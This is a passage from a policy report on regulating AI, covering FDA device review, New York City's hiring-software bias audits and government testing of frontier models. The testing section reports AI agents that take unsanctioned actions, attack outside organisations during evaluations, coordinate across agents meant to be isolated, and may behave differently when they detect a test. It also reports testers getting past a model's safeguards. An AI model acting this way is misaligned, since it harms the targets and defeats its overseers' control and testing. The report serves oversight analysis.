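The FDA's rules are designed for devices that stay much the same after review. A significant change usually requires a new submission, which suits a hip implant better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. If each improvement needs a new review, the maker may leave a known weakness in place to avoid the paperwork.

The FDA allows planned updates through the predetermined change control plan, which it proposed in 2019 and Congress wrote into law in 2022. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and how they could affect safety. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then release any update that follows the plan without asking the agency again, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains.

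For example, the X-ray company could plan to retrain its program on images from new scanners, and promise to release a new version only if it finds at least as many collapsed lungs as the old one on a set of X-rays reserved for testing. A version that also looks for tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new submission.

Such a plan is only as good as its tests, which the maker runs itself. If the company keeps testing slightly worse versions, one may eventually pass by luck, just as a manufacturer that tries enough notified bodies may find one that passes a dangerous product. A careful plan would limit the number of attempts or require new X-rays for each one. The plan also doesn't help when the software stays the same but the patients or scanners change.

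So far, few makers have used this option. IntuitionLabs reports that about 10% of new AI clearances included a plan by 2025.

### What the FDA stopped reviewing in 2026, and what it didn't

Not all medical software needs clearance. A 2016 law exempts programs that advise doctors if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice and the program meets certain other conditions. In 2022 the FDA said that this exemption did not cover software that calculates a patient's risk of a disease, which seemed to include sepsis models. On 6 January 2026 it removed that statement and gave a risk score as an example of software for which it doesn't intend to enforce the rules, according to Mondaq's *FDA Loosens The Reins*. The software's inputs must still have an established relevance to its recommendation. Epic's current model combines the results of many small decision trees, and it might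 not qualify if doctors can't follow how it reached a score.

The January changes also let more wearable devices estimate measures such as blood pressure or blood glucose without review, as long as they are only for general wellness. A device that prompts users to take specific medical action does not qualify.

The agency was stricter with radiology. On 1 April 2026, it refused a petition to exempt four types of AI software from the 510(k) process under certain conditions. These included programs that look for cancer or rank urgent scans. The FDA had cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through this process in 2025 alone, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the FDA's reasons for refusing included varying performance, the risk of false results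 and the limits of monitoring after sale. The same concerns apply to risk scores, as the Epic model showed, so it's hard to see why radiology software needs review when risk scores may not.

The FDA also lost about a third of its specialist reviewers of AI imaging and software in 2025, according to World Journal's *AI醫療過失投訴暴增*, a Chinese-language summary of the Reuters investigation. The health department told Reuters that it was trying to increase its capacity.

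Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, will be harder to compare with older devices. By June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses it, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August the agency published a discussion paper, which sets no policy but suggests a "competency assessment" inspired by the training of doctors. A model would first be tested on benchmarks, and its performance would then have to be confirmed in clinical use (National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)).

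### What drug approval catches and costs

The FDA asks much more of new drugs. Since 1962, American law has required drugmakers to show in well-controlled trials that a drug works. In most such trials, researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment, then compare their outcomes.

This requirement stops many drugs that looked promising. Hwang and colleagues (2016) followed 640 new treatments that had reached the last stage of testing, and 54% failed. They failed most often because they didn't work well enough, and about one in six failures was due to safety problems. Nobody knows how many cleared AI devices would fail a comparable trial, because so few have been through one.

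Even a controlled trial can measure the wrong outcome. In the 1980s the FDA approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed irregular heartbeats. When researchers later gave them to people who had survived heart attacks, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. An AI program that reads scans accurately could also harm patients, for example by finding more harmless abnormalities that lead to unnecessary operations.

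The stricter standard also takes more time and money. Moore and colleagues (2018) estimated that the main trials behind drugs approved in 2015 and 2016 had a median cost of $19 million. One trial at that price for each of the 255 radiology devices would have cost nearly $5 billion. Many small companies would have given up, and patients would have waited longer for the programs that do work.

Trials of AI can be cheaper when they use an existing health service. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women in a national screening programme to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings. This is much stronger evidence than a 510(k) comparison provides, but it took years to collect and applies to one AI system used in one way. A regulator that required such trials would still have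 to decide how far the results apply to the next version of the software.

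## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

American employers don't need approval to use software that ranks job applicants. But since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have an outside auditor check some of this software for bias every year, and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city's Local Law 144 as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law sets no minimum result, so software can't fail the audit.

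### Who has to do what

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* makes the employer or employment agency that uses hiring software responsible for complying, not the company that made it. Before the software screens anyone for a job or promotion, the employer must have a bias audit that is no more than a year old and post a summary of it online. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that software will assess them, and list the qualifications the software will consider. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

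The auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use the software, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the company being audited still pays the auditor, who doesn't need accreditation. New York neither approves auditors nor keeps a list of them, according to Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring*.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use is a separate violation. An employer that used unaudited software every day for a year could owe nearly $550,000. Mondaq's *New York City Releases New Guidance On Law* (2023) explains that the law requires no action on an audit's results, so an employer can keep using software that shows a large gap between groups. Applicants can still sue under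 discrimination law.

### The impact ratio

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out a calculation that every audit must include. The auditor takes each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the software moves forward, and divides it by the rate of the most selected group. The result is the impact ratio. The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

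| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Asian women | 295 | 135 | 45.8% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. Only the Native American women fall below 0.8 here. If the software had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90. With 17 applicants in that group, chance could easily explain the difference, but the published summary doesn't have to include a margin of error.

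The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do, but must still publish the group's size and selection rate. This keeps some unreliable numbers out of the summary, but it also means the smallest groups get the least scrutiny. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups.

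If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, all ten could be men, and the ratio would still be 1.00.

### What a good ratio leaves open

The impact ratio can't show whether the software picks people who can do the job. Software that chose at random would score close to 1.00, given enough applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a journalist who answered an AI interview tool's questions entirely in German and received 6 out of 9 for competence in English. A tool with this flaw could still treat men and women equally. A low ratio is also open to interpretation, because the software may be measuring a skill the job requires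 that is less common in one group.

The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, although federal law bans discrimination on both grounds. A tutoring company settled a federal lawsuit over claims that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60, according to Consumer Reports. Software that did this could still have good ratios for sex and race in the audit. Software can also discriminate by age when employers don't enter an applicant's age. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) notes that software can infer such traits from a graduation year, or from speech and facial patterns in a video interview.

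Readers may also learn little about an employer from the ratio it posts. An employer can rely on an audit of data pooled from several companies if it contributed its own data or has never used the software. Suppose one company's software selects 250 of 500 men and 125 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.5. The other companies in the pool together have 9,500 applicants of each sex and select half of each group. The pooled ratio is 0.975, and the first company can post that figure as its own.

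Auditors have a lot of freedom in other respects. They can limit the data to one region or period if they disclose the restriction. The rules also let them decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

Despite these gaps, the ratio has one advantage over TÜV Rheinland's visits to PIP, because it measures what the product does. It is easy to calculate, and two auditors with the same data should get the same answer. A ratio of 0.5 across thousands of applicants would be a good reason to investigate.

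### 391 employers and 18 audits

Wright and colleagues examined how many employers had published anything. They started with companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, added the country's top 100 internship providers and some employers they knew from a pilot study, and removed those with no presence near New York. They drew 391 at random from the remaining 511. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and job listings as an applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

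Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to applicants, and only 11 had posted both. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The true rate among such employers may be even lower, because the pilot study had looked for companies with published audits. But the students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent by email.

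The study found no audit online for about 95% of these employers, but it can't show how many of them were breaking the law. An employer may not use such software, may not have heard of the law, may have commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it, or may have hidden the audit somewhere on its website. The 18 audits found would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used software that the law covers, but 9% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't identify those that don't.

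The difficulty comes mostly from how the city defined the software the law covers. The law applies to software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rule, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of its staff. A company that gives the software's score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and references 25% needs an audit. If it raises the interview to 45% and cuts references to 15%, it no longer needs one, although the software and the weight given to its score haven't changed. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and applicants can't see the weights. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* warned while the rule was still a draft that its definition was too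 narrow.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its software wasn't covered.

The audits that employers published look good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fell below 0.8. Several also had clients who paid for an audit of software the law covered and then declined to publish it. Auditors have a commercial interest in saying that bias is common, but some independent evidence supports their account. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though it may have stopped using the software in New York.

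Employers have a good reason to hide bad results. A published ratio of 0.6 could help an applicant or regulator bring a discrimination case, which might cost the employer far more than the city's fine. Since the law sets no minimum ratio, publishing a bad result doesn't protect the employer. Bad results may therefore go unpublished, so an applicant who sees a good ratio online learns little about how hiring software usually performs.

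### How the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, reported on how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The auditors called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

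These are potential violations, and one company may account for several. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for a consultancy that offers help with such audits, so they benefit if employers expect stricter enforcement. They also report that the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. This makes the city's record look worse, because reviewing those companies could reveal bad audits but not employers that had skipped the audit.

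DLA Piper reports that the agency decided whether companies had broken the law without using its workbook for these reviews or consulting the city's technology office, although it could have done both.

The agency mostly waited for complaints, and it received only two about hiring software, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. That low number is not reassuring, because when the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even a perfect helpline would miss many violations, because applicants who never receive a notice can't know that software rejected them. Employers that ignore the law completely are therefore among the least likely to attract complaints.

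Sources disagree about whether the agency could have done more. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's office concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. The law's text doesn't require the city to wait for a complaint before going to court, but it also doesn't give the agency a right to inspect an employer's software.

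In its reply, the agency said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. By relying on complaints, it would have found little evidence either way. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and check whether employers renew their audits each year. It refused to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also didn't commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

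### A more active agency in 2026

The agency has changed since then. Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner in January 2026. In September he announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, and the mayor plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). On 1 October the agency and two others warned companies that they can't escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm (Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026)).

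The agency now has the kind of staff it would need to check a bias audit properly, but so far it has focused mainly on other work. Its $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash in September, for example, was about delivery workers' pay. A bill introduced in the City Council would create an AI oversight office within the agency, with its own complaint portal. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, and does not change private employers' audit duties.

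In December 2025 New York State amended its human rights law to say that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. President Trump, however, has told federal agencies to give such cases low priority (National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*). A bad ratio is now more likely to have consequences under state law, but this also gives employers another reason to keep it private.

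### Was it a useful first step?

Supporters can argue that a weak law was worth having because it got employers used to disclosure and created a group of people who know how to audit hiring software. Wright and colleagues, despite their findings, conclude that the law is achieving these "first steps". They think its main benefit may be making employers ask what their software does and whether they need it. One employer told them it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York. That reduces the risk of biased software, but the people who now read the applications may be more biased than the software, and nobody has to audit them.

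The evidence for a habit of disclosure is weak. Soon after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported finding only five companies' results. Wright and colleagues' pilot study found 14 employers with audits within a month, and the lists the city agency later used contained 32. These searches used different methods, so the increase may partly reflect better searching. Even if the whole increase is real, a few dozen companies over two years is a small number for a law that covers every employer using such software in the city.

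The case that the law created auditors is stronger. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe how their firm, Eticas, collected audits carried out under the law and built software to automate the required tests. They ran into problems with the data, the groups covered and the choice of measures, and published them so that other legislators could learn from them. But demand for audits doesn't guarantee that the audits are good. Employers need a document that satisfies the city, and for two years the city hardly checked what was in it.

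Most of these faults have fairly simple remedies. Wright and colleagues suggest extending the law to any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. They also suggest a public register of audits and a minimum impact ratio. A register would make missing audits easier to spot, provided the city also knew which employers used the software. A minimum ratio would give a bad result some consequence, but it could also tempt vendors to adjust their software until it just passes, even if the changes didn't make it better at choosing people.

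Illinois, by contrast, has since January 2026 banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to tell workers when they use AI in covered decisions (National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026)). The ban targets the harm directly, and employers can't avoid it by changing the weight they give a score. But a rejected applicant sees only one decision, and proving a discriminatory effect usually takes figures for hundreds of applicants. The employer has those figures, and a published audit would reveal them.

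## Government testing of the most capable AI models

In Britain and the United States, developers of frontier models decide whether government testers see a model at all. That gives them more freedom than New York employers, who decide for themselves whether the city's law covers their hiring software. Britain set up its testing body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in 2023. The American body began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and it got a longer name in the autumn of 2026, after Trump decided that AI should be called "super intelligence".

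Neither body can block a release. They test what developers give them, tell the developer and other officials what they found, and sometimes publish it.

### What the testers receive

CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so every major American developer now takes part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI mainly tests whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

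Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. An ordinary chatbot refuses most requests for help with hacking, so testing it would measure how well it refuses. The modified version shows what a user could do after getting past the safeguards. CAISI says experts from across government can join its evaluations and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Its announcement doesn't say how long testers keep a model or what happens if they find something alarming.

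AISI's access is also voluntary, but its testing has produced more visible results. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. A developer that learns of a weakness before release can fix it, or at least watch for it. Giving developers this warning is probably the most useful thing government testing does at present, though it depends on the developer wanting to fix the problem.

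The public sees only part of the results, and often late. In November 2024 the two institutes published a joint report on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after the company had released it. The American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases using methods already public. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing any of its assessments.

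### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on AI security on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the technology industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). An earlier draft would have given the government access to models for up to 90 days before release, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

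The White House's final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects secret government networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that this framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

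Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply with the order. The period also ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Their use of it could reveal faults that the testers missed. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but good at designing toxins, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

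The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Until the White House publishes it, outsiders can't tell what the government would regard as a bad result.

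### Two models the government did hold back

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic reportedly couldn't verify users' nationalities in real time, so it turned both off for everyone. Two weeks later the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra restrictions on cybersecurity questions.

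The government can therefore stop a model, but here it did not do so through its testing system. It never published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. According to Just Security, the basis was most likely a 2018 export-control law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company it needs a licence. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before Anthropic took it offline. Transformer nevertheless concludes that the evaluations had little influence and that the decision resulted from a struggle between White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders.

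Officials gave a different account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They said Anthropic hadn't taken seriously enough a request to fix problems. Multiple sources also said the government had warned the company that this release would be the first test case for the June order. Agencies still had until August to design the framework that the release was said to be testing.

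OpenAI was more accommodating. After showing officials the models' capabilities, it announced on 26 June that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners for the time being. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. The administration later allowed the full release.

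A company that has just seen a competitor lose its main product has a strong reason to agree to a "voluntary" request. That makes the June order stronger than its text suggests. It also makes a company's standing with the White House matter at least as much as its test results. A developer can't improve its model to meet a standard it hasn't been told. Anthropic said during the dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts", quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

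### A bill with a deadline for the government

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House of Representatives on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to judge whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

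The bill would generally require a developer to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, according to MeriTalk. But if the government didn't finish its review in time, the developer could deploy anyway.

The queue for European medical-device certificates showed a good reason for that exception. A deadline also stops officials from holding up a model because they dislike its developer. However, if the NSA has too few staff to examine a model before the deadline, the model is approved automatically. Suppose developers submit 20 models and major updates a year and the NSA can examine 12 of them properly. It must either let eight through unexamined or examine all 20 superficially. Developers would also gain from answering questions slowly, unless the regulations paused the deadline while the NSA waited for answers.

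| Arrangement | Must developers take part? | Time allowed | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI testing | No | By agreement | No |
| CAISI agreements | No | By agreement | No |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | No | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No |
| Export controls, as used against Anthropic | Yes | No fixed period | Yes, for foreign users |
| American AI Security Act (proposed) | Yes | 30 days, or 60 if extended | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline |

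The bill would lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Another House bill, unveiled in July, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Unlike a review before release, this power would also cover models already in use.

### What AISI found

In April 2026, AISI published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. One test was a simulated attack on a company's computer network, in which the model had to complete 32 steps to take full control. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, and it did so in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the underlying success rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The simulated network also lacked the active defenders that a well-protected company would have.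 The test therefore showed that a model could link dozens of steps into a complete attack, but not how often it would succeed against a real target.

That result concerns what a model can do when told to attack. Later, in August, AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions that models took on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs (8%). If the runs were independent, sampling error alone would allow a true rate of between 4% and 15%. Eight percent is a high rate for conduct that nobody requested, although the count doesn't measure how much harm any of the actions could have done.

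AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. The Next Web reported on 28 September that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such attacks reach their targets through software or services the targets rely on. Nobody had asked the models for an attack, and the targets were outside their assigned task.

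AISI ran the test in simulation and without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous hacking, so the 29.2% does not estimate how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use. As in any test, the model may also have behaved differently because it detected the simulation. Comparing the two models is more informative than either figure alone. The newer, more capable model went out of bounds more than four times as often.

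### Did anyone see the summer coming?

Real incidents are a check on these tests. On 11–13 July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. In September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

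By April, AISI's work on Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models were becoming able to break into networks on their own. But before July, no government tester had published a prediction that agents would attack outside organisations during an evaluation. AISI published its figures on unrequested actions in August and September, after the attack on Hugging Face. CAISI may have found something earlier, but it had stopped publishing in June, so outsiders can't know whether it did.

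Testing a model would have revealed only part of the danger. Anthropic's incidents also depended on mistakes in how the evaluations were set up, which a government tester running the model on government computers would not encounter. Someone would have had to inspect the developer's test environment to find them, and neither the June order nor CAISI's announced agreements mention such inspections.

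Testers can also miss a rare failure by doing too few runs. Suppose an agent breaks out of its task once in every 1,000 runs. A tester who does 122 runs has an 89% chance of seeing nothing wrong, while a developer that sets 1,200 such agents to work has a 70% chance that at least one will break out. The 70% figure assumes that the agents act independently, but the agents in July were exchanging messages, so one agent's discovery could spread to hundreds of others, which tests of one agent at a time can't measure.

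These incidents also happened before any release. Developers run new models internally for evaluation, further training and their own programming, sometimes for months. Except for export controls, every American arrangement in the table above is tied to when a model reaches outsiders. The proposed Act would not have required a review of a model that OpenAI was only testing internally.

### Who has actually delayed a release

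The clearest case of a test result stopping a release came from a developer's own tests. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In late September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company was shelving the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in those tests.

AISI had found the same kind of problem in the previous version, which went on sale anyway. OpenAI may have had stronger evidence about the new model, or it may have become more cautious after a summer of bad publicity and official inquiries. AISI, unlike OpenAI, could not act on what it found. This kind of decision protects the public only as long as the company stands by it, and OpenAI can reverse it without showing anyone its evidence.

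No account of the June interventions attributes the delay to a CAISI result. For GPT-5.6, officials asked for limits after OpenAI had presented the models' capabilities, and testing may have contributed to that request. This is still a weak record for a testing program that has completed more than 40 evaluations. It could be partly because most of those models were safe enough to release, but outsiders can't check that.

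### Small staffs and borrowed models

CAISI has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer puts this year's total closer to $15 million, including half of a two-year loan, and says AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned a few months later, and the head of CAISI's parent agency has been filling in since.

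More funding for CAISI is possible but uncertain. A draft House bill would authorise $100 million a year for it and establish it in law for the first time, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Another bill would raise its funding to $20 million.

AISI is the best-funded government tester in the world, but its access to models now depends on the goodwill of foreign companies and their government. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the American government had tested them. Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1, explaining that only a set of American organisations could use it, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted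 this as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, offered some reassurance when he told Parliament that the institute could still test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry, and pointed to Astra.

Even with full access, testers have to keep replacing their tests. Once a model completes all 32 steps of the simulated attack every time, testers can't use the exercise to distinguish it from a far more capable successor. Building a harder simulation takes months, and a developer may have released another model by then. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that older methods of testing agents look only at the outcome, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent could book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, so someone must read every step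 it took, which is slow across thousands of runs.

### Why use the state at all?

Governments know things that private testers don't. To judge whether a model brings someone closer to a biological weapon, a tester has to know which steps caused earlier attempts to fail, and states keep much of that knowledge secret. An evaluator without a security clearance may wrongly judge an answer harmless because it looks like textbook biology, or dangerous because it sounds technical. The same problem arises with hacking tools that only intelligence agencies have seen. Gottheimer makes this argument for his bill, saying outside organisations lack the clearances and capacity to replace government review.

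State testers also don't charge the developer a fee, so they don't depend on it for income. But they can still feel pressure to keep their access to its models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's legislature, says private evaluators have told her that they must be careful because they want companies "to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. AISI and CAISI face the same pressure unless a law makes access compulsory, because they have no legal right to test a developer's next model.

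Opponents worry most about political control. In October the White House was planning to move three senior CAISI officials into its own offices, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre might alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. The White House could also be tempted to seek harsher findings than the evidence supports against a company it is fighting in court, as it was with Anthropic. Classified benchmarks make either kind of interference hard to detect. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, says that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

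Some people welcome the move because being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and attention. Britain's experience partly supports this view. AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and according to the publication Transformer, such links help explain why AISI has more influence across government than CAISI does. But AISI still publishes some of its findings, so outsiders can compare them with what the government did. They can't do this with CAISI, which is publishing nothing as it moves closer to political power.

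Few people can do this work well, and developers pay them far more than governments do. Transformer reports that CAISI has some of the best technical staff in Washington, so their quality has been less of a problem so far than their small number and the fact that nobody has to listen to them. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has until about the start of February 2027 to recommend what the federal government's role should be, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026).

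## Experiments that changed how auditors and inspectors work

Most evidence on certification comes from scandals, which show how an examination can fail but not how often it does. The good records of certified companies can also mislead. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a voluntary programme that recognises safe workplaces, and it reports that members have injury rates far below the average for their industries, but a workplace needs a below-average rate to join and stay in.

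David Levine, an economist at Berkeley, explained the problem to Congress in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). Suppose 100 firms with average injury rates adopt the programme's methods, and the methods do nothing. Two years later, some of the firms will have fewer injuries by chance, and only those can join. The programme will look like a success because its members' injury rates will be low and will have fallen since they adopted the methods.

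To avoid this mistake, researchers need to compare similar organisations that face different examinations, ideally assigned by lottery. A few have done this, and the most informative experiment took place among textile factories in western India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat tried to make up for weak government inspections by ordering highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports, and the water and electricity could be cut off at plants that did not submit an audit.

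These rules are stricter than New York's rules for auditors of hiring software, but they didn't work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it hardly used them.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help in 2009 and 2010, using 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 plants under the new arrangement, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

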